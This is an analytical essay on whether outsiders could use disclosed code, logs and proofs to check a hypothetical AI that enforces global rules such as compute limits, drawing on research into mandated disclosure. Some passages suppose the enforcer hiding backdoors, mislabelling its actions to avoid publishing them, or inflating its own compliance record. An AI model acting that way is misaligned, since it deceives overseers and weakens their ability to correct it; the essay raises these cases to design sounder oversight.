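# Can Anyone Use What Is Disclosed? Audiences, Experts and AI Auditors as Checks on an Enforcement AI

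## What would an enforcement AI disclose, and to whom?

An enforcement AI is a hypothetical authority, run largely by artificial intelligence, that detects and stops violations of a small number of global rules. These might include a ban on engineered pandemics or a limit on the size of new AI systems. Nobody has built one. The idea appeals to people who expect AI to become so powerful that a single misuse of it, or a single war over who controls it, could do irreversible damage. An enforcer strong enough to stop any violator would itself be hard to stop, so a proposal for one needs some check on it. Proposals often rely on letting outsiders inspect how the system works and what it has done. The effectiveness of this check depends on who the outsiders are.

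### The proposals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify. Bostrom also describes a superintelligent machine that almost nobody notices from day to day, a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security. An enforcement AI with a short list of rules is a borderline case. It would levy no taxes and draw no borders, but it would probably have to stop anyone from building a rival, which is a large part of what makes a singleton.

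Bostrom's main worry about singletons is that a bad one would have no other states to correct it. In a world of many states, others can overtake a bad state, invade it, take in its emigrants or set a better example. Without these checks, much more depends on what people can learn about the system through disclosure and what they can do with that knowledge.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) proposes what is essentially an enforcement AI, in the form of an artificial superintelligence (ASI). The name comes from political theory, where a night-watchman state is a minimal government that does little besides protect people from violence and theft. Neyman's ASI would keep the peace between countries, stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, and stop anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that might act against it. Neyman also wants it to block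 early claims to outer space, AI-enforced authoritarianism and extortion in negotiations between states, though deciding what counts as extortion takes much more discretion than spotting tanks near a border.

To win the major powers' support, Neyman would first have them agree on a text that sets out the system's duties, much like the "model spec" in which an AI developer describes how its models should behave. Very strong transparency would then assure them that the developers had trained the system on that text and had not hidden a backdoor in the system, a secret way to make it serve someone else. Neyman is unsure whether the world could manage this, but thinks it reasonable to hope for something about half as good. This disclosure is meant for the major powers, who would check the system while it is being built, but a country facing an enforcement action ten years later would have other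 questions.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with human enforcers that fills in detail Neyman leaves open. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the race to superintelligence. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor training above 10^22. Owners would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities overseen by a Coalition Technical Body. If that body's methods could not give enough assurance about what the chips were doing, the chips would have to be shut down and stay off.

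Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. But their draft gives a fair picture of what an enforcement AI would do each day if it replaced most of the inspectors. It would count chips, monitor how people use them and switch some of them off.

### Code, logs and proofs

An enforcement AI could publish its code, its logs and proofs about its behaviour. The power-off rule in the MIRI draft is a convenient example for all three.

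The code, meaning the instructions that programmers wrote for the system, could show how they turned the rule into steps: what size of cluster triggers a check, how many failed checks lead to a power-off order, whether a human has to countersign, and who holds an override. But much of a modern AI's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Scher and colleagues put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions.

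A log is a time-ordered record of what the system did. It could show that a sensor in one building stopped reporting at a given minute, that two further checks failed, and that the order went out an hour later. For someone with a complaint about one event, a log is probably the most useful thing to have. But it contains only the entries that the system, or whoever runs it, put there.

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written so that a small program can check every step. It could show that, on every possible input, the code meets its specification, which states precisely what the code is supposed to do. For instance, it might establish that the system can't send a power-off order unless three checks have failed first. No amount of ordinary testing can guarantee this. But whether three failed checks amount to insufficient assurance under the treaty is a legal question that the proof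 doesn't answer.

### The audiences

What to publish, and in what form, depends on the reader. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) make this case about AI companies in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*. Both spent decades on corporate sustainability reporting. Wallace now works at Partnership on AI, which has published its own disclosure recommendations and is a client of Allison-Hope's. They argue that companies publish reports to help readers make informed decisions, and that different readers have different decisions to make. Investors decide where to put capital, governments decide what to regulate, and civil society groups decide what to campaign on. A score on a technical benchmark may help a researcher but mean very little to a policymaker. They also borrow a test from financial reporting, under which information is "material" if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably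 influence the decisions of the report's main users.

Their paper is an opinion piece by experienced practitioners, with no data on whether reports that start from the audience work better. It is also about companies, whose investors can sell their shares if they dislike what a report contains, whereas a country can't opt out of a global enforcer. Even so, it seems right to settle who the reader is and what the reader has to decide before asking what to publish. Their advice on timing applies less well. They recommend disclosing on a regular, predictable schedule, but a government whose data centre has gone offline needs the file within a day.

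For an enforcement AI, the readers and their decisions would look roughly like this:

| Audience | What it would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Governments with large technical agencies | Whether to go on supporting the enforcer, contest what it did, or push to amend or retire it |
| Governments without such agencies | Whether to accept an action on their territory or dispute it, and whose analysis to rely on |
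| Courts | Whether a particular action fell within the mandate, and what remedy the injured party should get |
| Researchers | Whether the system has a flaw, how serious it is, and whom to warn |
| Journalists | Whether an allegation is solid enough to publish |
| Citizens | Whether to back their government's participation, and whether to complain about harm to themselves |
| Other AI systems | Whether a task they are about to carry out would break the rules |

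These needs conflict. A court wants one complete file on one event. Researchers want nearly everything, because they often cannot tell beforehand which detail will matter. A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI models, describes this problem in *total research transparency would be nice* (2026). For a report on the risk that AI companies lose control of their models, METR had to send the companies a set list of questions, each with an obvious link to that risk, and the companies could redact what they shared. METR therefore had no way to come across a problem that nobody had thought to ask about. The staff member favours a regime in which everyone can see nearly everything an AI researcher sees, but admits that this would destroy most of the value of the companies' secrets. An enforcement AI would have a different reason to withhold information, because a full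 account of how it detects violations would also show people how to evade it.

*Treaty-Following AI* helps explain the last row of the table. It proposes that states deploy AI agents that follow instructions but refuse any action that breaches a designated treaty, an arrangement that needs no central enforcer. Such an agent has to work out how the treaty applies to its task. If there were also an enforcement AI, the agent would have reason to consult the enforcer's published rules before, for example, reserving a thousand chips.

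### Audience capacity

Publishing material for an audience does not make the audience able to use it. Audience capacity is the time, skill, independence and power that an audience needs to turn a disclosure into a justified judgement and a response. It comes down to five questions:

1. Can the audience obtain the material?
2. Can it find the time to examine it?
3. Can it understand it?
4. Can it tell whether the material is true and complete?
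5. Can it act on what it concludes?

An audience can get some of this capacity from an intermediary, a person or body that reads disclosures on its behalf, but qualified people are scarce.

Nuclear-test monitoring shows that access to data is not enough to make use of them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a global network of sensors that detect the tremors, sound waves and radioactive traces of a nuclear explosion. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that 301 of 321 planned stations are in place and that the organisation distributes about 14 terabytes of data and analysis each year, with 340 staff and a 2025 budget of $139.31 million. All 187 states that have signed the treaty are entitled to the results, but the organisation's analysis counts only as technical advice. *Enhancing the Role of National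 Data Centres in CTBT Verification* (Chaari, 2025) points out that the states make the final judgement on the nature of any event. Its framework for a competent national centre includes trained people who stay in the job, working tools and procedures, and funding.

Many signatories lack these. CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* offers them accounts, training and computer systems, the last particularly for the poorest, landlocked and small island states. It began in 2022, 26 years after the treaty opened for signature. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records two new national data centres for the year.

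An enforcement AI would probably be harder to follow than this. Seismology is a mature science, and a state that doubts the Vienna data can combine them with readings from local stations and other networks, but it has no independent source for checking the reasoning inside a neural network. The precedent is also incomplete, because the test-ban treaty has not entered into force and so no state has yet been able to use the data to demand an on-site inspection under it.

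### An invented case

Suppose an enforcement AI operates under a version of the MIRI rules. A small state has one large data centre, with chips equivalent to about 400 H100s, which its hospitals, universities and weather service share. The AI deactivates the chips remotely and sends the government a notice citing the rule on hardware whose use the AI cannot verify. The government wants to know whether the shutdown was lawful. It has five days to respond, the period that MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives for answering an inquiry.

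The rule requires chips to be shut off when the enforcer lacks assurance about their use, whether or not anyone has misused them. The government therefore settles little by showing that the hospitals did nothing wrong. It has to find out whether the checks really failed, and whether the enforcer applied the treaty's standard for "sufficient assurance".

The code and the proofs are on a public website and take minutes to obtain. From the log, the enforcer releases the order, the time and a page of reasons, but it withholds the sensor readings on the ground that they would help others avoid detection. The MIRI draft similarly requires a state that takes cyber or military action to explain itself publicly, but keeps the details of tests on new AI models secret unless the technical body's director-general thinks releasing them is necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Suppose the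 government protests and receives the full log on the second day.

That leaves three days to read a log of 40 million entries. At one entry a second, one person reading without stopping would need about 463 days, and the ministry has two suitable engineers. They search the entries from the hours around the shutdown and hope that the cause is there.

The code compares a confidence score with a threshold of 0.50, and at 01:52 the score fell to 0.31. The engineers understand the comparison, and the published proof guarantees that the system never orders a shutdown while the score is above the threshold. But a neural network produced the score, and nobody in the ministry can tell from its weights why the score was 0.31. It is unclear whether anyone elsewhere could.

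The small state is better placed than most outsiders to check whether the log is true, because the data centre is on its territory. Its staff can compare the log with the data centre's own meters, and Scher and colleagues note that power draw, heat and network bandwidth give some clues to what chips are doing. The government could also invite inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical tools for this kind of verification are not feasible yet, but that physical access can often substitute for them. It is harder for the state to check whether the log is complete, because local meters will not show whether the enforcer left out a contrary satellite reading or tolerated the same score from a data centre in another country.

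Suppose the government decides, on balance, that the shutdown was unlawful. Under the MIRI draft, the dispute can go to an Executive Council, which initially consists of only the United States and China and decides by unanimous consensus. The small state can present its case but has no vote. Leaving the treaty takes twelve months' notice, and during that time the council may act to ensure that the state keeps no capacity to pursue superintelligence, which could well mean that the chips stay off. Neyman's proposal includes a panel to resolve ambiguities about the night watchman's duties, but the panel's membership is not yet settled, and changing those duties would require a consensus of the major powers. Under either proposal, the action cycle that begins with disclosure is complete only if someone with influence over the enforcer takes up the government's findings and the enforcer changes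 its conduct in response.

If the same data centre had been in China, the file would have been identical. The Chinese government would have had far more engineers to examine it and its own intelligence to compare with the log. It would also have had a seat on the council, whose members can veto the technical body's decisions, so it could have reversed the shutdown without reading the log.

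## When has published information changed behaviour?

Many readers of ordinary disclosures have the same trouble as the small state that can't use an enforcer's file. Laws require companies and public bodies to publish nutrition labels, pollution figures, crash ratings and accounts, and researchers have measured whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil offer a theory of why some of these laws work and others don't.

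Targeted transparency laws make an organisation publish specific, standardised facts to change particular behaviour. They differ from older right-to-know laws, which open up government in general so that the public can hold officials to account. Publishing all of an enforcement AI's code and logs would be closer to right-to-know disclosure. The theory of targeted transparency is still useful here because it covers what happens after publication, but its evidence comes mostly from companies and their customers.

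### The action cycle

When a targeted transparency law works, Fung and colleagues argue, events follow a sequence that they call the action cycle:

1. Readers notice and understand the new information.
2. They make different choices because of it.
3. The discloser notices and understands the change in their choices.
4. It improves its products or practices.
5. The improvement reduces the risk, or raises the quality of the service, that the law was about.

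Fung and colleagues open with the example of rollover ratings for sport utility vehicles (SUVs). In 2000, after 271 people had died in crashes involving faulty tyres and top-heavy SUVs, the US Congress required the ratings for new cars. A five-star car had at most a 10% chance of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash, and a one-star car at least a 40% chance. In 2001, thirty SUV models earned only one or two stars and one earned four. By 2005, only one model had as few as two stars, and twenty-four had four. Fung and colleagues count this as a success, and it probably was one, but there was no comparison group. The deaths were also national news, so buyers and carmakers may have been reacting to the scandal as much as to the ratings.

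Information can change behaviour without doing any good. Shoppers who read a nutrition label might switch to a biscuit with less sugar but more saturated fat, which wouldn't lower their risk of heart disease. Fung and colleagues call a policy effective only if the discloser's response substantially advances the aim of the law.

Most of the theory concerns what keeps the cycle going. People have little time and decide largely by habit, so new facts change what they do only if the facts fit into existing routines. The facts have to help readers get something they want, reach them when and where they decide, and make sense to them. A letter grade in a restaurant window does all of this. A chemical safety sheet on a factory wall does much less. In one study, workers understood only about 60% of the contents, and a worker who understood all of it might still have no other job to go to. Simple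 information can also fail. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government published a five-colour scale of terrorist threat that anyone could read, but it left people unsure what to do.

The same conditions apply to the discloser. Readers' reactions have to affect something the discloser's managers care about, reach them in time to be useful, and be clear enough for them to understand. Carmakers often need three or four years to design a new model, so they can't respond quickly to a fall in sales. A cereal maker may blame a drop in sales on a rival's advertising when shoppers are avoiding sugar.

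Disclosers can also improve the published figure without fixing the problem. Some factories reduced their reported pollution by changing how they estimated it. In Pennsylvania, which published death rates for heart surgery, more than half of the surgeons in one survey said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Similarly, if outsiders judged an enforcement AI by how many of its shutdowns a court later overturned, it might improve its record by not acting on doubtful cases, including some real violations.

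### A few disclosers, many readers

Before any of this can happen, somebody has to decide what the law will require, and opponents of disclosure usually have the advantage. A disclosure rule burdens a few organisations, which have good reason to lobby against it, while its benefits are spread over many readers, each of whom gains too little to organise. Fung and colleagues take this point from the political scientist James Q. Wilson and develop it in a later chapter of the book, *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, to explain why disclosure laws tend to follow a scandal and often weaken once the scandal leaves the news.

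Gaps in disclosure laws often reflect lobbying. When Congress required nutrition labels in 1990, it exempted restaurants and fast-food outlets. After pressure from cattle farmers, it also exempted fresh meat, although red meat was among the main sources of the fats linked to heart disease. Factories that had to report toxic releases could estimate them in various ways and change methods without notice.

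Some disclosure laws improve over time, and this is more likely when readers have an organisation that keeps pressing for better information or when some disclosers expect to gain from it. Some food companies came to support labels because they had healthier products to sell. Company accounts have improved unevenly since the 1930s, partly because large investors employ people to read them and partly because many companies can raise money more cheaply when investors trust their figures.

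### Eight verdicts

The book covers eighteen policies, fifteen American and three international. Fung and colleagues chose fairly mature policies with potentially important consequences, not a random sample. Eight of the American policies had enough quantitative research to judge their results, and the table gives the book's ratings for those eight.

| Policy | Fit with readers' routines | Fit with disclosers' routines | Verdict |
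|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | High | High | Highly effective |
| Restaurant hygiene grades, Los Angeles | High | High | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending by race, sex and income | Moderate to high, through community groups and regulators | High when a bank seeks a merger, otherwise low | Highly effective |
| Nutrition labels | High for some shoppers, low for others | Moderate | Moderately effective |
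| Factories' toxic releases | Low | Low to moderate | Moderately effective |
| Workplace chemicals | Low for workers, moderate for firms choosing suppliers | Low to moderate | Moderately effective |
| Heart-surgery death rates, New York and Pennsylvania | Low | Low to moderate | Ineffective |
| Advance notice of plant closures | Low | Low | Ineffective |

The pattern fits the theory but is a weak test of it. The same people scored the fit and drew the verdicts from the literature, and with only eight cases the match could easily be coincidence. Some of the verdicts are also less certain than they look in a table. The heart-surgery entry combines two states that seem to have had different results. In Pennsylvania, 87% of cardiologists said the report card had little or no influence on where they sent patients. In New York, death rates after bypass surgery fell significantly in the first three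 years, but patients and managed-care insurers didn't seem to use the figures, and the better hospitals didn't gain market share. If publication helped there, it was presumably not through patients' choices.

Mortgage lending is the most interesting case for an enforcer because few individual borrowers looked at the data. Community groups used the data instead to build public cases against particular banks. These groups had leverage because a separate law, the Community Reinvestment Act, made regulators consider a bank's lending record when it asked to merge with another bank. Between 1993 and 2000, home-purchase loans to black borrowers rose by 94% and those to Hispanic borrowers by 140%. But one of the studies Fung and colleagues cite found that most of the growth in lending to minorities came from lenders the Act did not cover, so they may have judged the disclosure too generously.

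### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display the A, B or C grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie published the best-known study of this rule in 2003. Fung and colleagues report its finding that mandatory grade cards raised revenue by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade ones, and lowered it by 1% at C-grade ones. Average inspection scores rose by 5.3%. Jin and Leslie also compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and concluded that grading had cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. If these figures are right, every step of the action cycle worked.

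The last step is now in dispute. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the hospital data, extended them and added records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before Los Angeles introduced grades, so illness there was bound to fall afterwards. They then ran a placebo test, applying the same method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. Those counties showed the same "effect" as Los Angeles.

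Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply, saying that admissions in Los Angeles did fall relative to the rest of California. They concede that the fall is clear only when compared with the centre and north of the state, and is not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, but a regional outbreak that came and went would produce the same pattern and seems the simpler explanation. This does not show that grades have no effect on health. A few outbreaks account for most admissions, and Ho and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper that better research designs lack the power to detect even a substantial effect.

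The evidence is stronger for the earlier steps of the cycle. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. Adding a prominent alert to the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

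Restaurant hygiene scores can improve without kitchens getting cleaner. Fung, Graham and Weil's Transparency Policy Project acknowledges some evidence that Los Angeles inspectors have become more lenient over time. It also cites Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which drew on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Restaurants are at least scored by outside inspectors, whereas an enforcement AI that calculated its own compliance statistics would have more room to inflate them.

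### Water reports

Fung and colleagues treat America's drinking-water reports as a missed opportunity. In 1993 a parasite in Milwaukee's water supply made about 400,000 people ill, and three years later Congress required water suppliers to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. The reports were technical, up to a year out of date and hard to compare between towns. The reports in Washington, D.C., told customers that their water was safe while officials knew that it contained lead. Worried customers could also do little, since nearly every water supplier has a local monopoly. Under the theory, we would expect little improvement.

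Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The law required suppliers serving at least 10,000 people to mail a water-quality report to every household, while smaller ones only had to make it available. Before 1998, the large suppliers averaged about one violation each every two years. Mailing the reports reduced their total violations by 30 to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57%.

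Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the analysis with more than 46,000 water systems across the country. They found that health-based violations fell by about 33% and that the reduction lasted at least four years. In this larger dataset, the requirement to disclose seemed to matter more than the method of disclosure. Mailing the reports or posting them online may have reduced violations slightly further, but those results were less robust.

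The two papers give different explanations for why disclosure worked. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, their summary of the Massachusetts study, Bennear and Olmstead suspected that suppliers acted to avoid the complaints they expected from voters. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from compiling the reports, because suppliers already had to send the same data to the state. Fourteen years later, with Baker, they favour learning. They doubt the political explanation because the effect didn't vary with customers' income, race or party. That is reasonable evidence against pressure from particular kinds of customers, but it doesn't answer their earlier point that suppliers already had the data. Managers may also have taken more care simply because somebody might read the report.

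Market pressure is the only explanation that both papers discount. By Baker and colleagues' generous estimate, drinking accounts for about 3% of household water use, so a supplier would lose little household demand even if every household switched to bottled water for drinking.

There are reasons to treat the 33% with caution. State agencies reported only about 76% of health-based violations to the federal government. Earlier research found water suppliers sampling in ways that helped them avoid recorded violations, and Baker and colleagues couldn't check for this nationally. Even the smallest suppliers had to provide a report on request, so no group was entirely exempt from the rule, and Congress was spending about $1 billion a year on water infrastructure over the same period. Disclosure probably helped, but the size of its effect is less certain. The Transparency Policy Project notes that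 a 2011 report by Congress's audit office was less optimistic than the Massachusetts study.

Even so, this is probably the most encouraging finding in the literature for using publication to restrain an enforcement AI. Monopoly suppliers with poorly informed customers behaved better once they had to publish their failures. But these suppliers answered to regulators, who had set limits for some 90 contaminants, and customers could see in the reports when a supplier had broken one. Bennear and Olmstead conclude that disclosure supplemented this regulation rather than replacing it. An enforcer's reports would be comparable only if some other body defined its violations and could punish them.

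### Hiring software in New York

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test the software each year for racial and sex bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

For *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers software only if it largely replaces or outweighs human judgement, and in practice each employer decides whether its own software does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or is exempt from it. Nearly all of the published audits showed the software passing a common rule of thumb for discrimination.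 The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. An audit of the city's enforcement, published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, found that the responsible department had received two complaints in two years. The department itself reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Rejected applicants have no obvious way of knowing that software was involved, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers complied.

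An enforcement AI could exploit the same weakness. Suppose it had to publish a file on every "enforcement action" but could decide what counted as one. It might slow a data centre's network connection for a week, call this a routine check and publish nothing. The affected government might never realise that the enforcer had caused the slowdown.

### Three gaps in AI data rules

New York's law was poorly enforced, but disclosure rules can also fail by requiring the wrong information, or by getting the right information to people who cannot use it. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) find all three problems in rules about the data that developers use to train AI models. Their main examples are California's AB 2013 and the European Union's AI Act. Ho is a co-author, and the paper draws on Fung and colleagues' book.

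Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the distance between a law's goal and the facts it makes companies disclose. For example, a Californian may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her personal data. AB 2013 requires the developer to say whether its datasets contain personal information, but she learns almost nothing from that answer if the model was trained on much of the internet. She would need to be able to submit her own details and get a yes or no, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires this.

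The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone makes companies do. AB 2013 does not assign an agency to enforce it and has no provision for checking whether disclosures are true. Enforcement will probably fall to the state's attorney general under a general consumer law, with penalties of at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books may invite a much more expensive lawsuit, so it could be rational to disclose nothing and risk the fine.

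The impact gap remains even if the disclosures are relevant and true. If every model that writes news well has learned from copyrighted articles, a customer who objects can read an accurate disclosure from each developer and still have no acceptable model to buy. Shen and colleagues also cite the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue more broadly that most people can neither understand nor use the many mandated disclosures they receive.

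The paper is conceptual, so it shows how these rules can fail but doesn't measure how often they do. Still, the invented shutdown case from earlier has versions of all three problems. The government needed to know whether the enforcer had tolerated the same confidence score elsewhere, and the file didn't cover that. Nobody independent had checked that the log was complete. And the council that could reverse the decision had no particular reason to listen.

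### What an enforcer's readers could do

*Transparency Policies*, a policy brief by Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007), lists six conditions under which disclosure tends to work. One is that uneven results must be acceptable. Congress banned lead in petrol, rather than making filling stations label it and letting drivers choose, because it would not accept children in some places breathing more lead than children in others. An enforcement AI seems much more like leaded petrol than like restaurant hygiene, because it isn't good enough for it to stay within its mandate only in the countries that read its logs carefully. By Fung and colleagues' standard, then, disclosure should support firm limits on an enforcer rather than be the main restraint.

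Disclosure could still be useful support, depending on what readers can do with it. Most have very little choice. Fung and colleagues remark that a hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant, although a C might persuade more people to eat at home. A country under a global enforcer can't opt out like that, and under the MIRI draft it might not get its chips back even if it left the treaty. The readers with real decisions to make are the major powers, which could amend the mandate, and any court with the authority to overturn an action. It would make sense to design the disclosures around those decisions first, even though the people with the most to complain about are likely to be outside these groups.

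Comparison looks more promising. Readers would have no second enforcer to compare with the first, but they could compare how the enforcer treated different countries. A standard public table could list every check, with the country, the confidence score, the threshold and the outcome. The two engineers in the invented case could have checked within minutes whether data centres elsewhere had stayed on with a score of 0.31, without reading 40 million log entries. Publishing the scores after a delay would make them less useful to violators, but a government in that position would need them in less than five days.

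The political imbalance would be different too. With only one discloser, no rival enforcer would stand to gain by being more open. But fewer than 200 governments could organise much more easily than millions of shoppers can, and small states could share the cost of a permanent staff to read the disclosures. An enforcement AI might also be better than a food company at noticing what its readers think, since it could read every complaint in full, though it might not change anything in response.

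A restaurant changes because it loses customers, but a country dissatisfied with an enforcer can't switch to another. The mortgage case suggests a substitute for that pressure. Banks gave the lending data little attention from day to day, but a lot when they wanted to merge and needed a regulator's approval. Designers could make an enforcement AI need approval in a similar way. It might need a vote of member states to renew its mandate every few years, to install a major software update or to place sensors in a new country, and its published record would be evidence in that vote. This would work only if the enforcer actually stopped when it lost the vote, as a bank had to when the regulator refused a merger.

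## Why do most recipients not read or understand disclosures?

Before member states could vote on an enforcer's published record, someone in each state would have to read it. But people seldom read the disclosures they already get. The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider think redesigning disclosures won't change this. Most of their critics accept that consumer small print fails, but dispute how widely the argument applies and what to do about the failure.

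### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) criticise laws that make a knowledgeable party, such as a lender or a doctor, give a less knowledgeable one a standard package of information before a decision. They claim that this way of supplying information regularly fails, though they don't deny that information can help people decide.

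They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred such mandates, including rules for pawnshops, dog breeders and sellers of halal food. Their evidence that mandates fail comes from a survey of other researchers' studies, not from testing these rules. The main examples are loans, consent to medical treatment and contract small print. One Illinois law on loans, which they consider typical, explains the refund for early repayment in one long sentence about ratios of scheduled monthly balances, which seems unlikely to help a borrower choose a lender.

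Ben-Shahar and Schneider attribute the failures to the number of things that have to go right. Lawmakers must pick a real problem and specify the right facts, companies must interpret the rule and assemble the data, and readers must notice the result, understand it and use it. Fung and colleagues' action cycle also stops if any step fails, but they think careful design can keep it going, whereas Ben-Shahar and Schneider think the conditions are too many and too demanding. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, a Regulatory Review essay based on their later book, they argue that if disclosure could work, it would be working by now, because policymakers have spent decades trying summaries, charts, scores and simpler wording.

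Some disclosures fail through overload, when one document holds more than its reader can process. Whalen, in *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure*, gives the example of iTunes users, who faced 15,000 words of terms before they could buy a 99-cent song. Reading those terms would take an hour at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute.

Disclosures also accumulate, and even a short, clear one can go unread when many others compete for the same reader's attention. When the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau redesigned its mortgage disclosure, the new form did well in laboratory tests. But Ben-Shahar (2014) points out in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that it is only one of at least 50 forms a borrower receives when signing for a real mortgage, which together easily exceed a hundred pages. Other laws require the other forms, which cover matters such as insurance, tax and fraud,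 and no single agency has the authority to reduce the total. Ben-Shahar compares attention to a common pasture, because each lawmaker who adds a form uses up some of the attention that the other forms need and has no reason to take that loss into account.

The accumulation argument holds however good each document is, because 50 excellent forms are still too many to read. The broader claim that disclosure does not work is too strong if it means that publication never changes anything. American water suppliers seem to have broken fewer health rules once they had to report their violations, although their customers could do little with the reports. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mostly ask whether disclosure helps readers make better decisions, but they briefly acknowledge that it may also make companies behave more efficiently.

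They also think good intermediaries replace mandated disclosure and don't need it for their work. That may be true of a restaurant critic, who can eat the food. But someone reviewing an enforcement AI would have no logs to review unless a rule made the enforcer hand them over.

### Test each disclosure, or regulate instead?

The legal scholar Ryan Bubb reviewed the book in *TMI?* and found much of it convincing. Bubb retells its account of a day spent reading every disclosure, from the small print in a paused television advertisement to the label on the toaster. But Bubb thinks the book's argument applies mainly to disclosures meant to improve careful, deliberate decisions. Others are meant to prompt quick, intuitive reactions. A large C in a restaurant window probably works partly this way, since it can put off a customer who doesn't know how inspectors award the grades. Bubb has separate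 criticisms of that approach, but rejects a general presumption against disclosure and calls for rigorous tests of which disclosures work.

The mixed results from restaurants, hospitals and water suppliers support Bubb on this. However, the mortgage form passed its tests, and a researcher who gives people one form in a quiet room leaves out the other 49 forms, and so can detect overload but not accumulation. A fair test of an enforcer's monthly report would put it in a ministry official's inbox with everything else that arrived that week, and check whether the official noticed a serious error in it.

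Other replies appeared in The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015). Eric Orts cites energy-efficiency labels and greenhouse-gas reporting as successes the book leaves out, and Charles Howland finds the book's critique weaker for environmental, health and safety risks. Ginger Zhe Jin, whose study of restaurant grades is disputed, values the book's list of pitfalls but doubts that they justify dismissing disclosure altogether.

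Lauren Willis makes a different objection in The Regulatory Review, agreeing that disclosure fails but calling this a symptom of weak regulation. People facing 30 prescription-drug plans dislike the choice because they can't know what medicines they will need, not because the leaflets are long. Willis also discusses car sales in which the buyer drives away before a lender has approved the loan. The seller can later cancel the deal or push the buyer into a more expensive loan, and by then the buyer's old car may be gone. A law against such sales would help that buyer, while a clearer form would do little.

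The invented shutdown has the same structure. The ministry's engineers already understood the rule, and better documents would not have explained the confidence score or given their country a vote on the appeal.

Willis does agree with Ben-Shahar and Schneider that disclosure alone should have no legal consequences. This would be a useful rule to apply to an enforcer. Without it, the enforcer could publish a new procedure on page 180 of a technical annex, wait for the deadline for objections to pass, and treat every government's silence as consent. A charter could say that publication never makes a procedure lawful, and that a government keeps its right to challenge an action even if it missed the notice.

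### 244 hours of privacy policies

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long it would take an American internet user to read, once each, the privacy policies of all the websites they visit in a year.

They began with the policies of 75 popular websites, which ranged from 144 to 7,669 words. The median was 2,514 words, or about ten minutes at 250 words a minute. The number of websites was harder to estimate, because the audience-measurement company Nielsen had weekly and monthly figures but no annual ones. At home, for example, the average user visited 40 different sites in a week and 119 in a month. Four weeks with no repeats would have given 160, so the monthly figure was about 74% of that total. McDonald and Cranor assumed that the same percentage would apply when they added up twelve months. With a similar calculation for websites visited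 at work, they arrived at 1,462 sites a year:

1,462 policies × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

McDonald and Cranor estimated that reading privacy policies would take a person 181 to 304 hours a year, with a central figure of 244. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, but its tables support 244.) The central figure is equivalent to 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. Valuing working time at twice the average wage and leisure at a quarter of it, they put the national cost at $781 billion a year, compared with about $260 billion in American online sales in 2007.

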